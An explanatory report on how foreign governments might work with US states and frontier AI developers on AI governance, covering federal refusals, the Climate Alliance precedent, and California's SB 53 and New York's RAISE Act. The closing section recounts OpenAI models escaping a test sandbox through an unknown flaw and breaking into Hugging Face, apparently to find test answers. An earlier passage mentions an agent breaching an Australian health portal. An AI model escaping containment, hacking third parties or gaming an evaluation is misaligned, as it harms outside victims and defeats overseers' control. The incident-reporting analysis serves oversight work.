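# US states and companies as partners for foreign governments in AI governance

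## Why would a foreign government look for American partners outside Washington?

Frontier AI governance consists of the laws, agreements and working practices that governments and companies use to try to limit the dangers of the most capable AI models. A small number of companies, usually called frontier developers, train those models. Most of the leading ones are American, so decisions made in the United States affect the rest of the world. Since 2025 the US federal government has opposed much of the international effort to write rules for the technology. A foreign government can still try to work with US states, chiefly California and New York, which have passed laws on frontier developers, or with the companies themselves. Dealings between a state, province or city and foreign governments are called subnational diplomacy.

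### Governing models that others build

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that are important as markets or rule-makers but host no frontier developer. France and Canada were boundary cases because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but the estimated computing power used by both companies falls below California's legal threshold for a frontier model, 10^26 operations in training. None of the twenty can license or tax the companies whose models it has to govern, and timing adds to the problem. A model acquires its dangerous abilities in training and passes them on to every product built on it, so a government that first examines the model as a finished product is already late.

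The dependence extends to hardware. Five American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (April 2026). Finland's foreign minister, Valtonen, argued in *AI and a Case for European Confidence* that a country should know where anything essential comes from, who controls it, and what happens if the supply stops.

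Foreign governments can regulate AI at their own borders, as the EU does, but Schwab and colleagues report a dispute over how much influence this has abroad. Some argue that strict European rules need not spread, because a developer can sell the identical model everywhere and change only the paperwork. Others respond that some of the EU's safety requirements apply to the model itself, and that a separate model for each market would cost too much. The analyst Anton Leicht is more sceptical than either side. He holds that these countries' laws were never going to constrain frontier development much, and that governments would do better to regulate how people use the models. If he is right, a government that still cares about what happens before release needs a partner in the United States or China, where frontier developers work, who can reach the companies.

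### What Washington has refused, and what it has not

The federal position became visible at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. About sixty countries, including China, signed the closing declaration, but the United States and Britain declined. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative sector. Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'* cited his warning a year later in its report on the next summit, in New Delhi.

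In Delhi in February 2026, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He complained that too many international forums, including the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, kept up an atmosphere of fear. On the same day, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, announced that all forty members of a new UN expert panel on AI were in place. He wants the panel to do for AI roughly what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science. According to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*, Kratsios also told a session on American AI exports that complete self-sufficiency in AI was unrealistic for any country, and offered American technology as the way to get both autonomy and quick adoption.

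Washington then took that offer to the second summit of Pax Silica, a US-led grouping, in June 2026. There, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity, which IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) describes as a call for partnerships among free-market economies. Helberg argued that governments should treat AI mainly as an opportunity and only secondarily as something to restrict.

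The refusals became more forceful in September. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported that President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Hours earlier, Guterres had asked for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. The next day Kratsios repeated the point to the Security Council, saying that the future "will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He accepted international dialogue as long as it did not become governance.

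Then, in the same week, Washington made an agreement about AI risk with its main rival. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, and the White House announced a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about incidents. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the official fact sheet. The Chinese State Council confirmed both the dialogue and the channel but used the term AI, as the two texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show.

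Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and Chinese governments would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one side calls the other. The talks still went ahead. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik. On 19 November, in Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He met Xi the same day, and the Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge of more cooperation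 on AI, as summarised in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

The administration consistently rejects any international body with authority over American developers, but it has not rejected talks with single governments or the exchange of testing methods. In June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber security partnership, which joins the United States to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, publicly urged organisations to act on AI-driven cyber risk. The United States was also a founding member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing institutes, and hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, under President Biden. How much American officials contribute to the network today is harder to judge.

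### What a federal partner would supply

A willing US government could give a foreign one five things, and any substitute is worth as much as it can deliver of them.

1. Binding rules, meaning duties on developers that carry the force of law. An example would be a statute that forbids the release of a model until its developer has tested whether it can carry out cyberattacks.
2. Information. Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent (a model that acts on computer systems by itself) had breached a government health data portal, as VOA recounts. A government in that position wants to hear about the breach immediately, from somebody with a duty to report it.
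3. Model access, which lets outside experts examine the model itself and not only the company's description of it. Permission to do so before release is called pre-deployment access. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Other countries soon wanted to learn from the British work, the technology secretary Liz Kendall told Reuters.
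4. Enforcement: the power to investigate a developer, penalise it, or stop it. Washington has tools here that nobody else has. In mid-2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks because of federal export controls, according to Fortune (2026).
5. Lasting commitments, with a voice in international bodies. The standard instrument is a treaty that survives a change of government. For AI, the example would be American membership of an international agency that sets standards and verifies that developers keep to them.

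A US state has a legislature, courts and an attorney general who can sue. It can put legal duties on companies that do business within its borders, and frontier developers can't easily avoid California. But a state does not control exports, run a foreign intelligence service or hold a seat at the UN. The Constitution bars it from making treaties, and valid federal law overrides state law. A state can therefore do the most about the first item on the list, at least until Washington intervenes, and the least about the last.

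A US state cannot sign a treaty, so it usually works with foreign governments through a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written statement of intended cooperation that normally has no legal force. National governments use MOUs too. British and Australian ministers signed one between their testing institutes in Canberra on 25 May 2026. According to the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the institutes will share information on what frontier models can do, research emerging risks, develop testing practice together and perhaps exchange staff. If one side loses interest, however, the other cannot enforce the agreement in court.

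Companies offer voluntary commitments, which are weaker in form because no law requires them. AISI, for example, evaluates OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under agreements that depend on the companies' consent. Such commitments can achieve a great deal, as the Mythos evaluation did. They can also lapse when a company's interests change or a government interferes, and in 2026 British access to American models came into dispute.

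### The argument for one national voice

Federal officials object to these partnerships on the principle, which predates AI, that a country needs a single voice in foreign policy. If California promised the European Commission one arrangement for incident reports while the State Department was negotiating another, the Commission could not be sure of either. A governor might also give away something Washington hoped to trade, or provoke retaliation that harms the other forty-nine states, whose voters have no say in who governs California. The talks with Beijing make the worry more concrete, because an incident channel between two nuclear powers is a bad place for a second American negotiator with different instructions.

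Kratsios has come close to making this argument. Anews' *US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council, "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," and advised other countries to do the same for their own people. He was objecting to foreign control over Americans, not to states acting abroad. Taken literally, his statement also covers state legislators, but the administration plainly does not read it that way, since Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025.

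The argument that the United States should speak with one voice in foreign affairs is strongest when a state makes promises that look like national ones. It is much weaker when a state regulates companies at home and publishes what it learns, because a foreign official can read a public document without negotiating with anybody.

### What other governments managed among themselves in 2026

Britain organised much of this cooperation. In April Kendall said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, and that this should not weaken its relationship with the United States. The Australian MOU followed in May. In October Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership. *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (Cabinet Office, 2026) sets out regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, evaluation methods and emerging risks, with Five Eyes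 channels for sensitive reports. The two governments were more cautious about joint testing, saying they are "exploring" coordinated evaluations.

The broadest effort came from Norway and Finland, which launched a joint appeal on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland published it as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, by independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Norway's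 prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the appeal for global oversight of frontier AI models at its launch. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the appeal is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation. "Mandatory" testing requires a government that can impose it, and the signatories do not govern the leading AI companies.

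Foreign governments' own laws mostly do not fill the gap. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Yet only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the public bodies that carry out evaluations had the power to act on their findings.

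## What did the US Climate Alliance achieve after the 2017 Paris withdrawal?

Climate policy is the closest American precedent for foreign governments that want to bypass the federal government on AI. On 1 June 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty under which countries set their own targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions and report on their progress. Governors Andrew Cuomo of New York, Jerry Brown of California and Jay Inslee of Washington State formed the US Climate Alliance the same day. Their founding statement, published by the Washington Governor's Office, committed their states to the national target that Trump was abandoning, of cutting emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. They also promised to meet or exceed the goals of the Clean Power Plan, President Obama's rule for power stations, and to share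 what they learned about policies that worked. The Alliance has no power over its members, so only a state's own voters can hold its governor to the target.

The three founding states had about 68 million people, more than a fifth of US GDP and at least 10% of US emissions. Ten more members, including Massachusetts, Virginia and Puerto Rico, had joined by 5 June, according to the U.S. Climate Alliance's *United States Climate Alliance Adds 10 New Members* (2017). The Environmental and Energy Study Institute's early count was 13 states and one territory, with 32.3% of the US population and 37.7% of GDP. In its report on 2018, the State of Maryland said the alliance had 23 member states and a full-time staff. Hultman, Clarke and colleagues counted 25 governors in *Fusing subnational with national climate action is central to decarbonization* (2020).

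Membership more or less stopped growing after that. The latest figure, in the Washington Governor's Office's *U.S. Governors and Mayors Supercharge State-City Climate Collaboration at Climate Week NYC* (2026), is 24 governors, whose states account for about 60% of the US economy and 55% of the population. They produce about 40% of the country's emissions, according to the U.S. Climate Alliance (2025). The Alliance is therefore strongest in states that already emit less per dollar of output, while Texas, the largest emitter, never joined.

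Mayors, companies and universities organised alongside the governors. We Are Still In, an open declaration of support for the Paris Agreement, appeared within days of Trump's announcement, and Hultman and colleagues counted nearly 4,000 signatories by 2020. In July 2017 Governor Brown and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York City, set up America's Pledge to calculate how these commitments would affect national emissions. Hultman and colleagues estimated that states and cities with climate commitments accounted for 65% of the US population, 68% of GDP and 51% of emissions. Together they would have been the world's second-largest economy, a comparison that advocates liked. It counts the whole economy of each place whose leaders had signed a commitment, although a mayor often has no control over the power stations that supply the city.

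### Diplomacy without a seat

Within a week of the withdrawal announcement, on 6 June 2017, Brown met Xi Jinping in Beijing, unusual access for a governor. He also signed a legally non-binding agreement on clean technology with the Chinese science ministry. Fiji, which presided over that year's UN climate conference, COP23, then made Brown its special adviser for states and regions.

At the November conference in Bonn, the federal government did not set up its usual national pavilion. The We Are Still In coalition set up its own, where Brown and Bloomberg presented the first America's Pledge report. The Alliance also joined Canada and Mexico in launching a North American Climate Leadership Dialogue, a legally non-binding forum for working together on subjects such as clean transport and power.

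All this showed foreign governments that a large part of the American economy intended to keep cutting emissions, and that a later president might well return to the treaty. No other country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement during Trump's first term. That was probably not the governors' doing, since China and the EU had their own reasons to stay, but the governors probably made staying a little easier to defend.

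The Alliance's member states could not negotiate in the UN climate talks. The Paris Agreement's exit procedure kept the United States in the treaty until 4 November 2020, so federal diplomats still negotiated the rules on reporting and carbon trading, while governors attended as guests. A foreign minister who wanted an American concession on the text still had to ask the State Department.

### The laws that members passed

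Members could do much more at home, where they regulate electricity, buildings and, in California's case, cars. In 2017 California extended its carbon market to 2030. The market caps emissions and makes companies buy permits for them. In 2018 the state passed a law requiring all retail electricity to come from carbon-free sources by 2045. Washington and New Mexico passed comparable electricity laws in 2019. New York went further that year, requiring carbon-free electricity by 2040 and an 85% cut in emissions across the economy by 2050. California, Vermont and Washington also restricted hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases used in refrigeration.

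These laws had the legal force a foreign government would want from a federal partner. State regulators could penalise utilities that didn't comply.

The Alliance's own contribution is harder to judge. It counts more than 2,300 "bold actions and innovative policies" by members since 2017, but this total is not very informative, because a law that closes coal plants and a minor programme can each count as one. Many members had also been passing climate laws for years. Bergquist and Warshaw (2023), in *How climate policy commitments influence energy systems and the economies of US states*, scored every state on 25 policies from 2000 to 2020 and found that the average state had tightened its policy considerably. Some early leaders, such as Texas and Ohio, later slowed down or reversed. The Alliance gave its members a common target, staff and a place to copy each other's rules. This probably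 helped, but the governors who joined were also the ones who wanted climate laws.

### How much of the fall in emissions belongs to the states?

Alliance members cut their net emissions by 24% between 2005 and 2023, compared with 16% for other states and 19% for the country as a whole. The consultancy Rhodium Group calculated these figures for the Alliance from federal data.

The gap of eight percentage points is modest in national terms. If members had cut emissions only as fast as the rest of the country, their 2023 emissions would have been higher by 8% of their 2005 level. Members produce roughly two-fifths of the national total, so the difference amounts to about 3% of US emissions. The comparison also starts in 2005, twelve years before the Alliance began, so the Alliance cannot have caused any part of the gap that opened before 2017.

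A good deal of the decline would have happened without any climate policy. Most of the members' progress came in electricity, where emissions have fallen 45% since 2005 and where market forces had the most effect. The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, calculated that carbon dioxide from American power stations fell by 819 million tonnes between 2005 and 2019. It attributed 248 million tonnes, or 30%, to the growth of renewables, and a larger amount to the replacement of coal by natural gas. An earlier EIA analysis called that replacement "largely market driven", because gas had become plentiful and cheap and new gas plants were easy to add. Slower growth in demand for electricity reduced emissions about as much as all the changes in fuel combined.

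The growth of renewables did not come mainly from Alliance states either. Wind power in Texas, Iowa, Kansas, Illinois and Oklahoma produced half of the emission cuts from renewables, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *How renewables, natural gas and flat demand led to a drop in CO2 emissions* (2019). Of those five states, only Illinois has joined the Alliance. Federal tax credits and strong winds supported wind power just as well in states whose governors had no interest in the Paris Agreement.

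The Alliance has a stronger case in transport. Members' transport emissions fell by 17% from 2005 to 2023, while those of other states stayed flat, and cheap gas cannot explain the difference. Stricter car standards and subsidies for electric vehicles probably contributed. Faster population growth in states outside the Alliance, such as Texas and Florida, may also have contributed, since the comparison does not adjust for it.

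Bergquist and Warshaw tried to separate the effect of policy from these other forces. They compared each state with itself over time and controlled for shocks that hit its whole region in a given year. An increase of one standard deviation in their policy index was associated with 5% less carbon dioxide per person from electricity and 2% less from the whole economy. The average state moved up by 1.76 standard deviations over the two decades, which would imply a cut of about 3.5% in economy-wide emissions per person. The evidence is fairly thin, since both results only just pass the usual test of statistical significance. They also detected no effect on coal-fired or renewable generation, which many of the policies target. Energy consumption was about 3% lower for each standard deviation. They found no evidence that stricter policy harmed jobs, wages or growth.

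*The Effects of Carbon Trading*, a working paper by Kramer and Lessmann (2023), found an effect of similar size from a single strong policy, California's carbon market. It compared California with a combination of other states whose earlier record resembled California's, and found that the market, which started in 2013, had reduced emissions by 6.3% by 2019. Neither study measures the effect of Alliance membership, but both suggest that determined state policy cuts emissions by a single-digit percentage, which is about the size of the gap between members and other states.

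Some of the emissions that Alliance members cut reappear elsewhere. Resources for the Future's *State Climate Policy Opportunities* modelled clean electricity standards in Alliance states and found that they would cut emissions there by 26 million tonnes in 2030. Emissions in other states would rise by 6 million tonnes, offsetting nearly a quarter of the cut, as federally subsidised investment moved towards the members. A state can also look cleaner partly because it buys goods such as steel and cement from outside its borders. IREES's *Can U.S. multi-state climate mitigation agreements work?*, from a research group at the University of Groningen, reports that Alliance states account for about 40% of national emissions based on what is emitted in their territory, but 52.4% based on what their residents consume. For New York and Massachusetts, the consumption-based figure can be more than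 1.5 times the territorial one.

### What the states could do alone, according to a model

Hultman and colleagues estimated how much the whole movement could cut emissions by 2030 without the federal government. They collected the policies of all 50 states, the 285 largest cities and a set of companies, removed the overlaps (a city's solar target may already count towards its state's), and entered the result into a model of the American energy system and economy. They compared three scenarios, measuring the emissions cut in each against 2005 levels.

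| Future | What it assumes | Cut by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Current measures | Policies already in force, including federal ones, and expected coal closures | 25% |
| Enhanced non-federal action | Leading states do much more, and a second group moves towards them | 37% |
| Comprehensive action | The same, plus an ambitious federal government | 49% |

The 25% is a forecast for the whole country, though it is often read as the contribution of states, cities and companies, and the paper's abstract encourages that reading. The figure includes the effects of federal rules and the closure of coal plants that had become uneconomic. However, the modellers left out promises that had no binding mechanism behind them.

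The 37% depends on much bolder assumptions. The leading states reach 60% renewable electricity and the second group 40%, while the third group makes no major changes. Coal falls to 7% of national generation, and electric cars make up 61% of new sales. Annual cuts still have to rise from 1% between 2005 and 2017 to roughly 2.8% after 2025. The paper calculates what would happen if many governments chose to act, which is little evidence of whether they would. Some of the researchers worked at organisations that supported the movement, and the paper lists the Alliance as one author's current address.

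Five years later, the forecast for current measures looks close. It put emissions 19% below the 2005 level by 2025, and Rhodium Group estimates that they were 18% below, after rising 2.4% that year. But a pandemic and the large federal climate subsidies of 2022 came in between, so the match doesn't prove that the states delivered their part. Reaching 37% by 2030 from there would take cuts of about 5% a year, a pace the model projected only with an ambitious federal government.

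### California and the carmakers

California had an opportunity to make an agreement directly with car companies. Normally only the federal government can set vehicle emission standards, but the Clean Air Act lets California set stricter ones if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants it a waiver. Other states may then adopt California's standards, and Bergquist and Warshaw counted 18 states with those standards, including California.

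In July 2019, as the Trump administration prepared to weaken the national standards, California announced an agreement with Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen. The companies would reduce the average greenhouse gas emissions of their new vehicles by 3.7% a year for model years 2022 to 2026. They could meet up to one percentage point of that with credits for advanced vehicles such as electric cars. They also agreed to respect California's authority to set standards.

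California accepted slower progress than the Obama-era rules had required, and the companies accepted faster progress than the coming federal rules, which turned out to require 1.5% a year. In return, the companies got predictable rules and could build one fleet for the whole country. The commitment applied to cars sold nationwide, so a buyer in Alabama also got a cleaner Honda. This reach is also the most attractive feature of the arrangement for a foreign government, because a company that dislikes designing separate products can carry one state's standard far beyond the state's borders.

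The federal government challenged California's efforts on both car emissions and carbon trading. In September 2019, news emerged that the Justice Department had opened an antitrust inquiry, on the theory that competitors who agree on emissions may be restricting competition. The department closed it in February 2020 without bringing charges. Also in September 2019, the EPA revoked the waiver that supported California's own car standards. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the federal government in the resulting litigation. In October 2019, the federal government also sued over California's carbon market link with Quebec.

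The agreement survived. In August 2020 the four companies, joined by Volvo, signed individual contracts with California, which made their promises enforceable while the state lacked the waiver. Hultman and colleagues had assumed this outcome in their lowest forecast, in which states and carmakers follow the California compromise and cars keep improving until 2025. The EPA restored the waiver in March 2022, under President Biden. By then it had issued stricter national standards beginning with model year 2023, so the contracts mattered mainly in the interval between two federal policies.

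The second federal attempt to revoke California's waivers was more effective. In 2025 Congress revoked three newer waivers, including the one for a rule that would have ended the sale of new petrol-only cars by 2035, and Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June. California and ten other states sued. The law that Congress used forbids an agency to reissue a rule in substantially the same form, so if the resolutions stand, a friendlier EPA could not easily restore these waivers as it restored an earlier one in 2022.

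A company's promise can weaken under such pressure, as the truck makers' did. In 2023 the largest truck makers agreed to meet California's standards even if a court or a later government removed the state's authority to impose them. In August 2025 four of them sued to escape the agreement, and the Justice Department joined them. The carmakers of 2019 had also faced a hostile administration, but they could expect it to leave office before most of the relevant models went on sale. The truck makers faced an act of Congress, and federal officials told them not to comply with California.

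### Treaties, money and a second withdrawal

State legislation could not keep the United States in the Paris Agreement, because only national governments and organisations of them, such as the EU, can be parties. President Biden rejoined in February 2021 with a letter to the UN. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The Alliance had no formal role in any of these steps.

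The other large gap was in funding. President Obama had promised $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects in poorer countries, and had delivered $1 billion when Trump stopped the payments in 2017. The states did not make up the missing $2 billion. Bloomberg's foundation covered the American share of the UN climate secretariat's budget, a few million dollars a year, but developing countries had agreed to the treaty partly because they expected public finance on a far larger scale.

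The states also depended on the federal government for data about their own emissions. Alliance members promise to track their emissions and report them to the world, but for 2023 they needed EPA figures that became public only after the Environmental Defense Fund obtained them through a freedom of information request.

The Alliance survived the second withdrawal as an organisation. *Global climate governance remains resilient under Trump 2.0*, a paper from November 2025, describes its membership as stable. According to the U.S. Climate Alliance's *Pressing Forward* (2025), the governors wrote to the head of the UN climate secretariat in January 2025 that they would continue America's work. They had already adopted the outgoing federal government's target of a 61–66% emissions cut by 2035. They also took over two programmes, on low-carbon purchasing and on electricity grids, that states had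 been running with the federal government. California also announced an MOU with Spain in September 2026, according to the Governor of California's *As Trump undermines America's alliances and energy security* (2026).

Individual memberships are less secure than the total suggests, because a governor can join the Alliance with a signature and a successor can leave just as easily. Virginia was among the ten that joined in June 2017. It must have left later, because its new governor, Abigail Spanberger, joined again by executive directive in April 2026, as WSLS's *Gov. Spanberger joins bipartisan Climate Alliance on Earth Day* (2026) reported. Laws and contracts last longer, so a foreign partner has reason to care more about what a state legislature has passed than about which coalitions the governor belongs to.

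Alliance members are on course to miss their pledge to cut emissions by 50–52% by 2030. Before the federal rollbacks of 2025, the Alliance's consultants expected a 39% cut by that date, so members were already well short under a friendly administration. With the rollbacks, the consultants expect 34%. Their forecast for 2035 fell from 48% to 39%.

The Alliance's answer is a set of extra policies that members could adopt together. Most are already in development or use in at least one state. If all members adopted them, 2035 emissions would be 20% lower than the new forecast and about 51% below 2005 levels, which is still around ten points short of the pledge. In 2025, Hultman's institute, the Center for Global Sustainability at the University of Maryland, estimated that the country as a whole could achieve a cut of up to 56% by 2035, but only if the federal government takes up climate policy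 again after 2028.

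## What do the California and New York laws give a foreign government?

A foreign government that trusts laws more than coalitions would start with California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, and quotes Newsom on California's role in shaping AI policy "beyond our borders". New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) closely follows the California law and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

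In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have made the largest developers undergo outside safety audits, build a way to shut down their models, and face clearer legal liability for harm. SB 53 was the compromise that followed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). It requires companies to disclose how they manage risk but mostly lets them decide how to manage it.

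### Which companies and which dangers the law covers

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company can't stay under the threshold by dividing the work into stages. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

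These definitions do not depend on where a company has its headquarters. A Chinese or European company with a large enough model would meet them too, although California would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no assets in the United States.

The law deals with "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must be a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of these things:

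- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

The definition doesn't require victims to live in any particular place, so as worded it would cover an attack that killed a hundred people in Toronto just as it would one in Los Angeles. It does exclude lawful activity of the US federal government, so California's law offers nothing to a foreign ministry worried about how American soldiers or spies use these models.

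### What anyone can read

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It must also cover the risks of models that the company uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

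SB 53 gets most of its force from requiring companies to follow their own frameworks. If a company's framework says it will not release a model until outside experts have tested whether the model can help design a pathogen, releasing the model without that test breaks California law and risks a penalty. But SB 53 does not require the company to promise that test. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures, and developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

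A company can also lower its own standard later. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. If a company's framework contains such a promise, SB 53 lets the company remove it as long as it publishes the change and explains why.

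The clause on standards gives foreign governments a little influence. Each framework must describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A company could probably satisfy this by explaining that it follows few of them. Still, a government that helps write an international standard can expect large developers to address that standard in public, without any agreement with California.

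Foreign governments may also be able to influence the definitions in SB 53. Every year from January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them, including the computing threshold. It must consider the thresholds in international standards and advice from academics, industry and "governmental entities". The law does not limit that phrase to American entities, so a British ministry could presumably submit advice. If federal law adopts its own definition, however, the department must align with it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

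Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report for each new model, no later than its release. The report must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can put this information in a system card, the technical document that companies commonly publish with a new model.

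The report is useful to officials abroad, but it may not appear until the day their own citizens start to use the model. Sharing a model with an outside body for evaluation or using it inside the company does not count as a release, so a developer never has to publish a report on a model it keeps for itself. The developer may also redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, though it must describe the kind of material removed and explain why.

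The documents are at least more trustworthy than ordinary publicity, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A foreign regulator who reads a framework benefits from these prohibitions without having negotiated for them.

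### What only California receives

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. They cover the models a foreign government knows least about, since a developer can use a model internally for some time before releasing it to customers. The office must restrict access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

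The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents. The law counts four kinds of event as one:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

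A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction, within 24 hours.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger to the public, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. The protection does not cover reports to foreign bodies, so a safety engineer who took the same evidence to AISI in London could not rely on it.

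Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Even for the smallest company the law classes as large, that maximum is no more than 0.2% of annual revenue. A foreign government that suspects a violation can write to the Attorney General, who decides whether to sue.

### Where New York differs

New York's legislature had passed a more demanding bill. Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing it with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, but legislators negotiated back some stronger provisions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026. The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

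The two laws differ mainly in how quickly developers must report an incident. New York gives them 72 hours and California gives them 15 days, according to the law firm briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

A new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, a financial regulator, will oversee the state's law. It will also assess large developers and publish annual reports, according to Government Technology. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad. California's Office of Emergency Services has much less room to make rules under SB 53. A foreign partner with views on what an incident report should contain might therefore have more success in New York, where officials could change some details without waiting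 for the legislature.

The penalties are slightly higher. If a large developer fails to report or makes false statements, the state's Attorney General can sue it for $1 million for a first violation, an amount the New York Law Journal (2025) called modest. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* puts the maximum for later violations at $3 million.

### A model escapes in California

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking other systems, and had confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. According to KQED, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools,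 apparently because they had inferred that it might hold the answers to their test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its testing.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this. No one is known to have been injured, and a break-in at one company falls far short of what the law counts as a catastrophe. KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that. It applies only when a model deceives its developer, and only if the test was designed to provoke the deception. If the escaped models had hurt someone, the test would not have excused OpenAI from reporting it.

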